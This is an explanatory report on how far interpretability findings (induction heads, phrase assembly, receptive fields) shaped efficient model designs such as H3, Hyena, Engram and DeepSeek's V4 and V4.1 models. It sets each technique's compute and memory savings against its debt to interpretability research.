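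If large models do have less capacity to compensate, protecting the right heads and weights would matter more in them. But these are also harder to find in large models. Zhang and colleagues warn that above 100 billion parameters, tracing a behaviour to individual components takes too much computation to be practical, so researchers have to use coarser or approximate methods.

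## Have findings about model internals led to cheaper designs for new models?

A laboratory that trains its own model can go beyond pruning or rounding a finished one and choose a design that avoids the waste from the start, as DeepSeek and Alibaba tried to do with their changes to attention. Two larger design changes arguably came from interpretability. In 2022, researchers at Stanford built H3, a layer that replaces most of a model's attention and needs less computation. In January 2026, DeepSeek published Engram, which looks up common phrases in a table so that the model doesn't have to work them out.

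### Induction heads

During training and prefill, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons that attention makes. Researchers have proposed many replacement layers that need less computation, but most of them made the model worse, and it was hard to tell which of attention's abilities they lacked.

Olsson and colleagues identified one such ability in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the Anthropic paper that Huawei later drew on for RazorAttention. An induction head repeats a pattern from earlier in the text, and it depends on a head in an earlier layer. In the "Dolores Park" example, the earlier head adds the identity of the previous token, "Dolores", to the vector for "Park". When "Dolores" appears again, the induction head's query matches the key for "Park".

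An induction head uses patterns in the text itself, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues argue that such heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Later work supports this for simple tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the models then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

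### H3

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, turned this ability into a test for *state space models*. A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size:

new memory = *A* × old memory + *B* × input

output = *C* × new memory + *D* × input

The memory doesn't grow with the text, so such a layer needs no KV cache. But the layer selects what to store before it processes the rest of the text, so it can discard information that is needed later.

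The researchers tested small two-layer models on two tasks. The first was to recall the token that had followed a special marker. The second was to read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and answer "2". Models using attention solved both. An existing state space model called Gated State Spaces scored 6.8 per cent on the first, where guessing gives 5 per cent, and 78 per cent on the second.

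Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens at different places, so they designed H3 to do both. H3 has a short-term memory that holds the last few tokens and a long-term memory for the whole text, with a multiplication after each. Suppose one unit of the layer has to store what follows "a", and the text contains "a 2". When the unit reaches "2", its short-term memory still holds "a", so the first multiplication passes "2" into the long-term memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication passes the stored "2" to the output. H3 scored 100 and 99.8 per cent on the two tasks.

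The team then trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, where an ordinary transformer reached a perplexity of 20.6:

| Layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3, the layer designed around the tests, was much better when the models had no attention. When two of the twelve layers used attention, its lead shrank to 0.2, presumably because those two layers supplied the missing ability. The practical version of H3 includes attention, so most of its advantage over a transformer would have been achievable without knowing about induction heads.

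That version also gave the best-known speedup, generating text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. With 1.3 billion parameters and prompts of 1,536 tokens, it generated 1,240 tokens per second on an A100, compared with 520 for the transformer. With prompts of 512 tokens, it was 1.5 times as fast. Training at a useful speed also depended on FlashConv, a method the same team developed for arranging the calculation to suit the chip. FlashConv did not draw on interpretability research.

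### Hyena

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 and removed attention altogether. A Hyena layer alternates two steps. The first, a convolution, adds up earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back they are. The second multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current token, so the output depends on the content. With a fast algorithm, the compute needed for the convolutions grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

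Poli and colleagues used a wider set of tests of the same kind, with larger vocabularies and texts of up to 131,000 tokens, and found that designs ranked in the same order on these tests as on ordinary text. This is useful to anyone short of chips, because training a two-layer model on an artificial task takes very little compute.

The paper reports that Hyena matched a transformer with 20 per cent less training compute. Its figures for models with 355 million parameters are 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations for Hyena and 4.77 × 10¹⁹ for the transformer, a saving of 18 per cent and a compute multiplier of 1.21. There was almost no saving at the smaller size tested. The saving comes entirely from the comparisons between tokens, which make up a smaller share of the work in a wider model, so a large model would save less at the same text length.

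The speedups were far larger for long texts. A Hyena layer was twice as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised way of computing attention, at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. It was slower below roughly 4,000 tokens. These times are for the layer alone, so by Amdahl's law the speedup for the whole model would also be smaller.

### What is left of them

Neither H3 nor Hyena is used in today's leading models under its own name. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined four model families that combine attention with layers that need less compute, among them Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. All four use designs other than H3 and Hyena for those layers.

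Nemotron-H's efficient layers have the clearest connection to H3. They are a later version of Mamba, a state space model that Tri Dao, one of the researchers behind H3, developed with Albert Gu. *Mamba* (2023) tested the model on the induction task, among others. A two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens still solved it perfectly at a million tokens. In a related copying task, the H3 design scored 57.0 per cent with its usual memory and 99.7 per cent with Mamba's, which stores information selectively, depending on its content.

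The practice of mixing layers that need less compute with a few attention layers has lasted better than H3's particular layer. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models that use such layers combine them with either some full attention or sliding windows. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three fixed-memory layers for every attention layer. Each fixed-memory layer begins with a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, which does the job of H3's short-term memory. But *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) traces the layer to a different line of research, on networks that store associations in a matrix.

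Interpretability research therefore *motivated* H3. Its designers used work on induction heads to decide what to test, and the tests shaped the layer. But interpretability was only one influence, since Fu and colleagues took the task with pairs from a 2016 paper on neural-network memory, and their multiplications from an earlier, more efficient form of attention. H3 nevertheless became the standard example in a 2023 dispute over whether interpretability researchers should publish.

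### Why look up a phrase?

Engram is more closely connected to a finding about what models do. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that much of any text consists of names and stock phrases. A transformer has no table for looking these up, so it has to assemble their meaning layer by layer.

Cheng and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek and Peking University, cite an experiment in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a model describe its own internal vectors in words. Given the vector for the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and it did not name Diana until layer 6. The model had used six layers of attention and feed-forward computation to work out something that never changes. Cheng and colleagues propose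 storing the result and freeing those layers for other work.

### From a phrase to a row in a table

Engram adds a module to a few layers of the model. In the main experiments, the module looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens at every position. Such sequences are called *n-grams*.

The software first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This cuts DeepSeek's vocabulary from about 129,000 tokens to roughly 99,000. These can still form almost 10 billion pairs and about a quadrillion triples, far too many for each to have its own row.

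Engram therefore uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns any n-gram into a row number. A simple version treats the tokens as digits of one large number, divides by the number of rows and keeps the remainder. If the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the table 97 rows, the pair of tokens 512 and 37 becomes 512,037, which leaves a remainder of 71, so the software reads row 71. (Engram's own formula is different but does the same job.)

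Unrelated phrases will sometimes share a row. To limit the effect of this, Engram has eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with about 2.3 million rows and its own calculation for choosing a row. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others. The software joins the 16 rows, of 80 numbers each, into one vector.

This vector is the same whatever the rest of the text is about, and it may be wrong for the context. A gate controls how much of it the model uses:

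gate = sigmoid(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* is the current token's vector and *k* is a key that the module computes from the looked-up vector. Both are rescaled to a standard size, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The gate is 0.95 if the two match well and the fraction is 3, and 0.05 if they match poorly and the fraction is −3. The module multiplies the looked-up content by the gate and adds the result to the token's vector. In the trained model, the gate was high at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

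### Experts or table?

DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, so many of their parameters already go unused for any given token. Cheng and colleagues asked how a developer should divide these unused parameters between the experts and the table. They trained models with the same total parameters and compute, and varied only the split.

The models did best with 75 to 80 per cent of the idle parameters in experts and the rest in the table. At 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the validation loss (average prediction error on text held back from training) was 1.7109 near the best split, compared with 1.7248 when all the idle parameters were in experts. Even with about 40 per cent in experts, the models did as well as those without a table. Putting nearly all the idle parameters in the table made the models worse, because a fixed table can't do work that depends on context.

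The team then trained two larger models on 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other, Engram-27B, had 55 plus a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | Engram-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
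| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about less common subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Finding several hidden items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points. Its table of results has 3.0 for MMLU and 3.4 for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.)

Although Engram is a memory, it helped least with recalling facts. A model trained without the table scored nearly as well on TriviaQA. Yet switching off the table in the finished Engram model cut its TriviaQA score to 29 per cent of the original, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. The table had taken over storing facts that the experts would otherwise have held.

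The improvement in long texts fits the idea that the table spares attention heads from local work. To check that the improvement wasn't just due to a better model overall, Cheng and colleagues took a copy of Engram-27B saved before the end of training, when its loss equalled that of the finished model without a table. They gave both models the same extra training on long texts, and the copy also scored 97.0.

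### What the gain is worth in compute

Loss figures like 1.7248 and 1.7109 are easier to interpret when converted into compute, and the copy just mentioned gives the most direct evidence for that conversion. After 46,000 steps, it matched the loss that the other model reached after 50,000, so the multiplier is 50 / 46 = 1.09. This is probably a little low, because the copy came from a run that still had 4,000 steps to go, and developers usually reduce the size of the adjustments towards the end of training, which lowers the loss.

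For the smaller models, the paper states no loss at a second compute budget from which to work out the rate of improvement, so the conversion needs a published scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. If a developer divides extra compute sensibly between the two, the part of the loss above 1.69 shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.154. At 6 × 10²⁰ operations, that part is about 0.691. Engram's gain of 0.0139 would reduce it to 0.677, which would otherwise take

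(0.691 / 0.677)^(1 / 0.154) ≈ 1.14

times as much compute. An older law, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, has the whole loss fall in proportion to compute^−0.05. It gives (1.7248 / 1.7109)^20 ≈ 1.18.

Both calculations assume that DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models improve with compute at the same rate as the ordinary transformers the laws are based on, and that this rate is the same for different training texts and tokens. Neither assumption is exactly true. For the 27-billion-parameter models, which had losses of 1.634 and 1.622, the two laws give 1.16 to 1.18, somewhat above the 1.09 from the direct comparison.

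A fair estimate of the multiplier is therefore 1.1 to 1.2, about the same gain as from Alibaba's gate. A laboratory with 10,000 chips could train as good a model as one with 11,000 or 12,000. The gain may be larger for work on long texts. After 41,000 steps and the same extra training, Engram-27B predicted long books, papers and code about as well as the finished model without a table, which gives a multiplier of 1.22.

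A bigger table lowers the loss further at no extra compute per token. With 18.5 billion parameters in the table, the loss fell to 1.610. Under the two laws, that improvement over the model without a table corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.3 to 1.4. But this model had more parameters in total, and its programming scores were lower than Engram-27B's. Alibaba's Qwen team also found that larger n-gram tables kept lowering the loss after scores on practical tests had stopped improving, so a multiplier based on loss can overstate the benefit of this kind of design.

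### Keeping the table in ordinary memory

For a country short of high-bandwidth memory, where Engram's table is stored may matter more than the multiplier. A mixture-of-experts model chooses experts only when a token reaches the layer, so the experts must be in memory the chip can read quickly. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can work them out in advance and fetch the rows from the server's ordinary memory while the chip computes earlier layers.

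Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters on an Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the first chip rules. A model with 4 billion parameters slowed from 9,032 tokens per second to 8,858, a loss of 1.9 per cent. One with 8 billion lost 2.8 per cent. Neither model had experts, the texts were about a thousand tokens or shorter, and the models fetched every row from ordinary memory. A few phrases account for most lookups, so keeping their rows on the chip should reduce the loss.

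DeepSeek has since used the design at full scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion in the main network, and adds sequences of four tokens to the design. The Engram parameters make up about 27 per cent of the idle parameters, close to the best split in the smaller experiments. At one byte per parameter, the Engram tables take up 196 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of an H200, but in normal operation they can be stored in ordinary memory instead.

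The saving doesn't apply during training, when each chip holds part of the tables. DeepSeek also keeps the tables in the chips' memory during reinforcement learning, when the model writes many attempts at a task, because the tables put too much pressure on the servers' ordinary memory. DeepSeek left out a small convolution from the original module because it improved the model too little to justify the complexity. The company's description of the module includes no comparison of the model with and without Engram, so the multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2 is based on the smaller models.

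### Did interpretability lead to Engram?

Lookup tables for n-grams are much older than the finding about Diana. Claude Shannon used n-grams to model English in 1948, and before neural networks became dominant, language models consisted largely of n-gram statistics. Cheng and colleagues cite several recent designs that add hashed n-grams to transformers. According to *The COUNT* (2026), much of this work has been done because larger n-gram tables improve models predictably.

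A rival team reached a similar design without the finding. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. It has 68.5 billion parameters, over 30 billion of them in n-gram tables. They present the tables as an efficient way to add parameters once extra experts bring diminishing returns. They found that adding tables works better than adding experts only when a model has many experts, and they advise against giving tables more than half of all parameters. They describe Engram as concurrent work.

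The finding could have helped more specifically with deciding where to put the table. LongCat-Flash-Lite adds its n-grams before the first layer. If early layers assemble phrases, a table should help most just before they do so, but after some attention has given the gate context to work with. Cheng and colleagues found that layer 2 was best, but they found this by trying a single module at each of 12 layers. They also had another reason not to use the first layer, since the software needs time to fetch the rows. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has its modules in the same two layers as Engram-27B, the second and the fifteenth. DeepSeek's stated reason is to spread memory evenly across its chips during training.

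The team did much of the paper's interpretability work after designing Engram. Using the logit lens, they found that Engram models reach their predictions in earlier layers than the model without a table. They also compared how the models represent names, and found that layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled about layer 12 of the model without a table. These findings support the team's explanation of why Engram helps with reasoning, but the test scores would be the same without this analysis.

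Interpretability research thus motivated Engram and afterwards partly explained it. A developer could write the same code without knowing how models assemble names, and Meituan's developers came close to doing so. DeepSeek's paper connects the design to interpretability in its opening argument, and there is no reason to doubt that this research encouraged the team.

### Two models that ignored their table

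The finding also doesn't predict when a table will be useful. The developers of Metis-1.6 added Engram-style tables to two models, and training left the gates almost shut in both. Their technical report, *Think Twice* (2026), gives 0.0141 as the highest average gate value after post-training. The table changed tokens' vectors by less than 0.85 per cent, and removing it would have made almost no difference.

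The report suggests that the models did not need it, because their first two layers are a type of Mamba layer whose convolutions already combine each token with the three before it. Collisions may also have made the rows too noisy. Neither explanation is fully convincing. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has convolutions in its early layers, yet Alibaba gave it a table of 51 billion parameters. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that collisions may even help, by preventing the model from relying too heavily on particular phrases.

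Size is another possible reason. The larger Metis table had 1.8 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Alibaba's, and the developers plan a table with 50 billion for the next version. If size is the reason, a laboratory couldn't reliably judge the idea from small-scale tests.

### Models built to be understood

Some researchers have instead designed models to be easier to interpret, but these models have so far needed much more compute. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all weights are zero. Each unit connects to only a few others, so the researchers could trace complete circuits, such as the one that closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it.

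These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, for both training and inference. Chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a block save little work. A mixture of experts saves work because it lets the chip skip whole blocks. The extra compute makes these models impractical for a laboratory short of chips, except for research on very small models.

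### Looking inside during training

Interpretability might also save compute during training by showing developers that something is wrong before they train further. In one of two modest examples from the work on lookup tables, the Metis developers could tell from the gates, without training a second model for comparison, that their tables weren't being used.

Liu and colleagues found a fault that was more useful to fix. An early version of their model gained less from its n-grams than expected, so they measured the size of the vectors entering and leaving each part. The output of the first attention layer was about ten times as large as the n-gram signal it was added to, so the signal had little effect. Scaling the signal up lowered the loss by 0.02, more than Engram's whole gain at the best split. This gain is relative to the faulty version, so it doesn't mean the model is that much better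 than other designs. Measuring vector sizes is also interpretability only in the broad sense.

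## How large are the gains that owe little or nothing to interpretability?

Engram lets a laboratory get perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more from its training compute. DeepSeek has made much larger savings by other means. Its technical reports describe each method separately, so readers can see which methods depend on knowing what happens inside a model.

### Using a small part of a large model

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that suit it best. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each layer has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, of which each token uses six. Each token uses 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3 per cent.

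At two operations per parameter used, V4-Pro needs 98 billion operations to generate a token, 33 times fewer than the 3.2 trillion a dense model of the same size would need. This comparison overstates the gain from the method, since a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be better than V4-Pro. The fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, which DeepSeek doesn't give.

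Mixtures of experts save arithmetic but need a lot of memory, because every expert has to be available. At 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes, which is more than five H200s can hold. When a chip serves many users, it also has to read most of the experts anyway. If the router spreads its choices evenly, the chance that a batch of 100 tokens leaves a given expert unused is

(1 − 6/384)^100 ≈ 0.21,

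so the chips read about 79 per cent of the experts for each round of new tokens. This is awkward for a country short of high-bandwidth memory.

Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, long before there were large language models to interpret. Developers now choose the number and size of the experts mostly by experiment. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, attributes the model's design to scaling-law experiments, in which a team trains smaller models and extrapolates the trend to larger ones.

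DeepSeek did inspect its model, in the broad sense, when the training of V4 became unstable. *DeepSeek-V4* traces the sudden jumps in error to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. The company found two remedies. One limits certain values in the experts to between −10 and 10. The other lets the router choose experts using slightly older parameters, and DeepSeek switches it on only after a jump because it slows training by about 20 per cent. The inspection was useful because preventing a failed training run can save a great deal of compute, although DeepSeek says it is still an open question why the remedies work.

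### Shrinking the cache

DeepSeek has reduced the size of the KV cache in several ways. Latent attention, which it introduced with V2 in 2024, makes each entry smaller. In each layer, the model stores one short vector per token, which all the heads share instead of having their own keys and values. In V4, this vector has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value. The example model with 8 key-value heads stored four times as many, 2,048 numbers per token in each layer.

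Compressed attention reduces the number of entries. V4 has two kinds of attention layer, one that merges every 4 tokens into one entry and one that merges every 128. Each merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns in training how to set the weights. Each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads. In the layers that merge 4 tokens, a small component called the indexer gives every entry a rough score for the current token:

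score of entry *s* = sum over index heads *h* of *w<sub>h</sub>* × max(0, *q<sub>h</sub>* · *k<sub>s</sub>*)

Here *q<sub>h</sub>* is a short query, *k<sub>s</sub>* is a short key for the entry, and *w<sub>h</sub>* is a weight that depends on the current token. The indexer works in 4 bits, so it takes little compute. The layer then computes full attention only over the highest-scoring entries. For a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro's indexer scores 250,000 entries, and attention uses 1,024 of them. The layers that merge 128 tokens into each entry have only about 7,800 entries and attend to all of them.

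DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent as many operations and 7 per cent as much cache. V3.2 was already a strong baseline because it used sparse attention.

The next model, V4.1-Flash, also shares the cache between layers. A few layers compute entries, and the layers above them reuse these. Most layers reuse the indexer's selection as well. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, only 4 of the 40 layers produce entries for the whole text, and three of those four merge tokens in pairs. The model therefore stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. An entry has 512 numbers at 4.5 bits, or 288 bytes, plus an index key of 128 numbers, which takes up 68 bytes with its scales. This gives

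2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token,

which is the figure DeepSeek reports. It is about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 437 times less than the first DeepSeek model's. That model had 95 layers, each with the same 4,096 bytes per token as in the earlier example. The reduction breaks down as follows:

| | First DeepSeek model | V4.1-Flash | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
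| Share of layers with their own full-length cache | all | one in ten | 10 |
| Entries per token in those layers | 1 | 0.625 on average | 1.6 |
| Numbers per entry | 2,048 | 512 | 4 |
| Bits per number | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Extra memory for index keys | none | 68 bytes per entry | 0.81 |

These factors can be multiplied because they all apply to the same quantity, unlike the speedups from different papers. Sharing between layers contributes the most. DeepSeek took the idea from earlier papers that had shown it to work, and does not present it as a result of studying what the layers do.

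The company did itself observe that, in the upper half of the model, an indexer can narrow the search for the indexers above it. The first one scans the whole text and picks up to 16,384 candidates, and the four later ones search only those. At one million tokens, this cuts the number of scores in that half from 5 million to about 1.07 million. Although the observation concerns the model's internals, any team designing an indexer would make observations of this kind.

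### How much the totals depend on long texts

The savings on attention are largest for very long texts. On a short text, attention takes little computation, and the number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic the model does per token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2, the model it replaced, has 37 billion, so V4-Pro does about a third more arithmetic per token on short texts.

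The reduction is also smaller than 437-fold on short texts, because that figure leaves out the windows of recent tokens. At one byte per number, these windows take up 128 × 512 × 40 bytes, or 2.6 megabytes, whatever the length of the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash stores about 3.5 megabytes in total, and the first DeepSeek model stores 389 megabytes, about 110 times as much.

The 437-fold difference in storage per token is also partly due to comparing V4.1-Flash with a deeper model. An ordinary model with 40 layers would store 184 times as much per token as V4.1-Flash. The operation counts are estimates that treat a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so the time saved may be less than the reduction in operation counts.

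Shrinking the cache also brings diminishing returns. The H200 in the earlier example had room for two users with texts of 100,000 tokens each. At 890 bytes per token, it would have room for more than 600, but it would reach the limit of its computing speed well before serving that many. Further compression would increase its output little, though it would still save disk space and make caches quicker to move between machines.

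### Running the prompt through half the model

An AI agent reads far more than it writes, since each file it opens and each search result becomes part of its prompt. In an ordinary model, every prompt token must pass through every layer, because each layer computes its keys and values from its own input vectors.

V4.1-Flash avoids half of this work. DeepSeek divided the model's 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. The decoder computes its long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output, so prompt tokens can stop at layer 20. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. A 100,000-token prompt requires 4 million passes of a token through a layer in an ordinary 40-layer model, and just over 2 million in V4.1-Flash. The idea owes nothing to interpretability. It comes from YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model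 uses a cache produced by the lower half.

The decoder's windows of recent tokens complicate this, because each decoder layer still computes its window from its own vectors. To fill these windows, the model must run the end of the prompt through the decoder. A token in the top layer can draw on the 128 tokens before it, each of those can draw on another 128 in the layer below, and so on through 20 layers. To get an exact result, the model would have to process the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens.

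That work is negligible for a long new prompt. But suppose an agent adds 500 tokens to a text that is already in the cache. The encoder needs 500 × 20 = 10,000 passes for them, and an exact result would take 2,560 × 20 = 51,200 more in the decoder. DeepSeek's solution, which it calls bounded replay, runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder, which takes 128 × 20 = 2,560 passes.

### What bounded replay owes to interpretability

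Bounded replay works because very little information travels the full 2,560 tokens. Suppose each layer takes a tenth of a token's new vector evenly from the tokens in its window and the rest from the token's old vector. Over 20 layers, a piece of information moves twice on average, by about 64 tokens each time, so it comes from about 128 tokens back. To come from 2,560 tokens back, it would have to move nearly the full width of the window in every layer.

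A model's receptive field is the region of text that contributes most to its output, a term borrowed from image-recognition networks. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) used the idea to explain why some models can handle longer texts than they trained on, which is interpretability in the narrow sense. DeepSeek says that a finding from a later paper, by Chen and colleagues, motivated bounded replay. They found that the real receptive field of windowed attention is much smaller than the theoretical one. Chen and colleagues were designing a more efficient form of attention, so their finding is closer to engineering than to interpretability.

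The method also saves storage. Companies keep the caches of past conversations on disk so that a returning user or an agent resuming its work doesn't have to wait for the model to process the whole text again. Moonshot's AI service, Kimi (2026), already has over 90 per cent of the input in its cache when people use its K3 model for programming. It charges a tenth as much for cached input as for new input.

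In V4, the windows of recent tokens took up nearly half of this disk space. V4.1-Flash instead keeps them in ordinary memory for a few minutes, and if a user comes back later, it rebuilds them approximately by replaying 128 tokens. The smaller entries alone would have cut the stored cache to a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's, and moving the windows off disk cuts it to about an eighth.

Halving storage is one of the larger savings with any connection to research on internals. The connection seems real, since *DeepSeek-V4* considers only exact ways to handle the windows, three in all, and DeepSeek accepted an approximation in the next model, once it had the finding. Even so, an engineer could have tried a shorter replay without the finding, and DeepSeek relied on its own tests before adopting one. It found almost no loss of quality, but warns that the approximation might still cause errors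 in situations it hasn't tested. Bounded replay is *motivated* by a finding about internals, but is interpretability mainly in the broad sense.

### Guessing ahead and overlapping work

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The main model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself, so the quality of the text doesn't change.

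V4.1-Flash's draft model, DSpark, has three layers and guesses five tokens at a time. If the main model accepts each guess with probability *a*, provided it accepted those before, then one pass yields on average

1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴ + *a*⁵ tokens.

This is about 3.7 for *a* = 0.8 and 2.0 for *a* = 0.5. The speedup is somewhat smaller because drafting and checking take time. It also shrinks when the chip is busy, since rejected guesses waste arithmetic that could have served other users. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each guess is to succeed, and the software checks fewer guesses under heavy load. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives no figure for the gain.

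Other savings come from kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. The experts of a large model are spread over many chips, so each layer has to send tokens to the right chips and collect the results. For V4, DeepSeek wrote one kernel that combines this communication with the calculation. It divides the experts into small groups and sends the tokens for the next group while the chip computes the current one.

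DeepSeek tested this approach on Nvidia and Huawei chips. It ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good software that doesn't combine the steps, and up to 1.96 times as fast where response time is critical, as in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether these figures are for the expert layers alone. If they are, the whole model gains less.

The approach also reduces the need for fast links between chips. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the token's vector. The expert does 6*hd* operations on the token, where *d* is the expert's width. That makes 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 in V4-Pro, where *d* is 3,072. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, such as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, would need a link of only about 163 gigabytes per second to keep communication from slowing it down.

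Writing kernels takes scarce expertise, and each make of chip needs its own. AI is making this less of an obstacle. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in K3's development. Moonshot also tested K3 on kernels for an unnamed non-Nvidia chip.

### A better way to adjust the weights

An optimizer is the rule that turns a measured error into changes to a model's weights. For years, the standard optimizer for language models was AdamW, which adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately, while Muon, another optimizer, treats each matrix of weights as a whole.

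Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. In the changes that training calls for, a few directions tend to be much stronger than the rest, so the model learns mainly along those. Muon brings all the strengths close to 1. It does so with repeated matrix multiplications, whose effect on each strength *s* in the final rounds is

new *s* = 2*s* − 1.5*s*³ + 0.5*s*⁵.

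A strength of 0.7 becomes 0.97 after one round and 1.00 after two, while a strength of 1 stays the same.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 because the model learned faster and training was more stable, but DeepSeek gives no compute multiplier. Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2* reports that Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same compute, model size and data. Other developers may find this benefit harder to get. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, argues that Moonshot's success with Muon depended on favourable conditions. Moonshot's models consist mostly of small matrices, which keeps the extra calculation manageable, and its way of dividing the work between chips happened to suit Muon.

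Muon comes from the mathematics of optimization and owes nothing to interpretability. It is less clear whether the same is true of a recent refinement. A layer usually stores the query weights of all its heads in a single matrix, so large changes to one head can affect how much the others learn. V4.1-Flash applies Muon separately to each head's query and key weights. DeepSeek says this handles the differences between heads better and outperforms ordinary Muon. Kimi K3 and GLM-5, a model from another Chinese laboratory, also use this version.

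The only fact about attention heads that the refinement uses is that they learn differently from one another, and DeepSeek cites research on optimizers for this. The refinement didn't require knowing what any head does, and an engineer who knew only that the matrix consists of separate heads might have tried the same thing.

### The components compared

The table lists the main components of DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1 models. The savings concern different resources.

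| Component | Saving | Purpose | Debt to interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | About 3% of parameters active in V4-Pro | Less arithmetic | None |
| Latent attention | 512 numbers per entry instead of 2,048 | Smaller cache | None |
| Compressed and sparse attention | V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's operations and 10% of its cache at a million tokens, with help from lower precision | Cheaper long texts | None claimed |
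| Cross-layer reuse | 4 of 40 layers produce a full-length cache | Smaller cache | Routine inspection at most |
| 4-bit cache | Nearly half of the 8-bit version | Smaller cache | Routine inspection |
| Encoder-decoder split | Nearly half of prefill | Cheaper prompts | None |
| Bounded replay | About half of the stored cache, and less work on short additions | Less disk space, cheaper prompts | Motivated, in the broad sense |
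| Speculative decoding | No figure | Faster decode | None |
| Combined expert kernel | 1.50 to 1.73 times faster | Less waiting for data | None |
| Muon | No figure | Cheaper, more stable training | None |
| Per-head Muon | Better than ordinary Muon, no figure | Cheaper training | Motivated by research on optimizers |
| Engram | Multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2 in smaller models | Better model for the same compute | Motivated |
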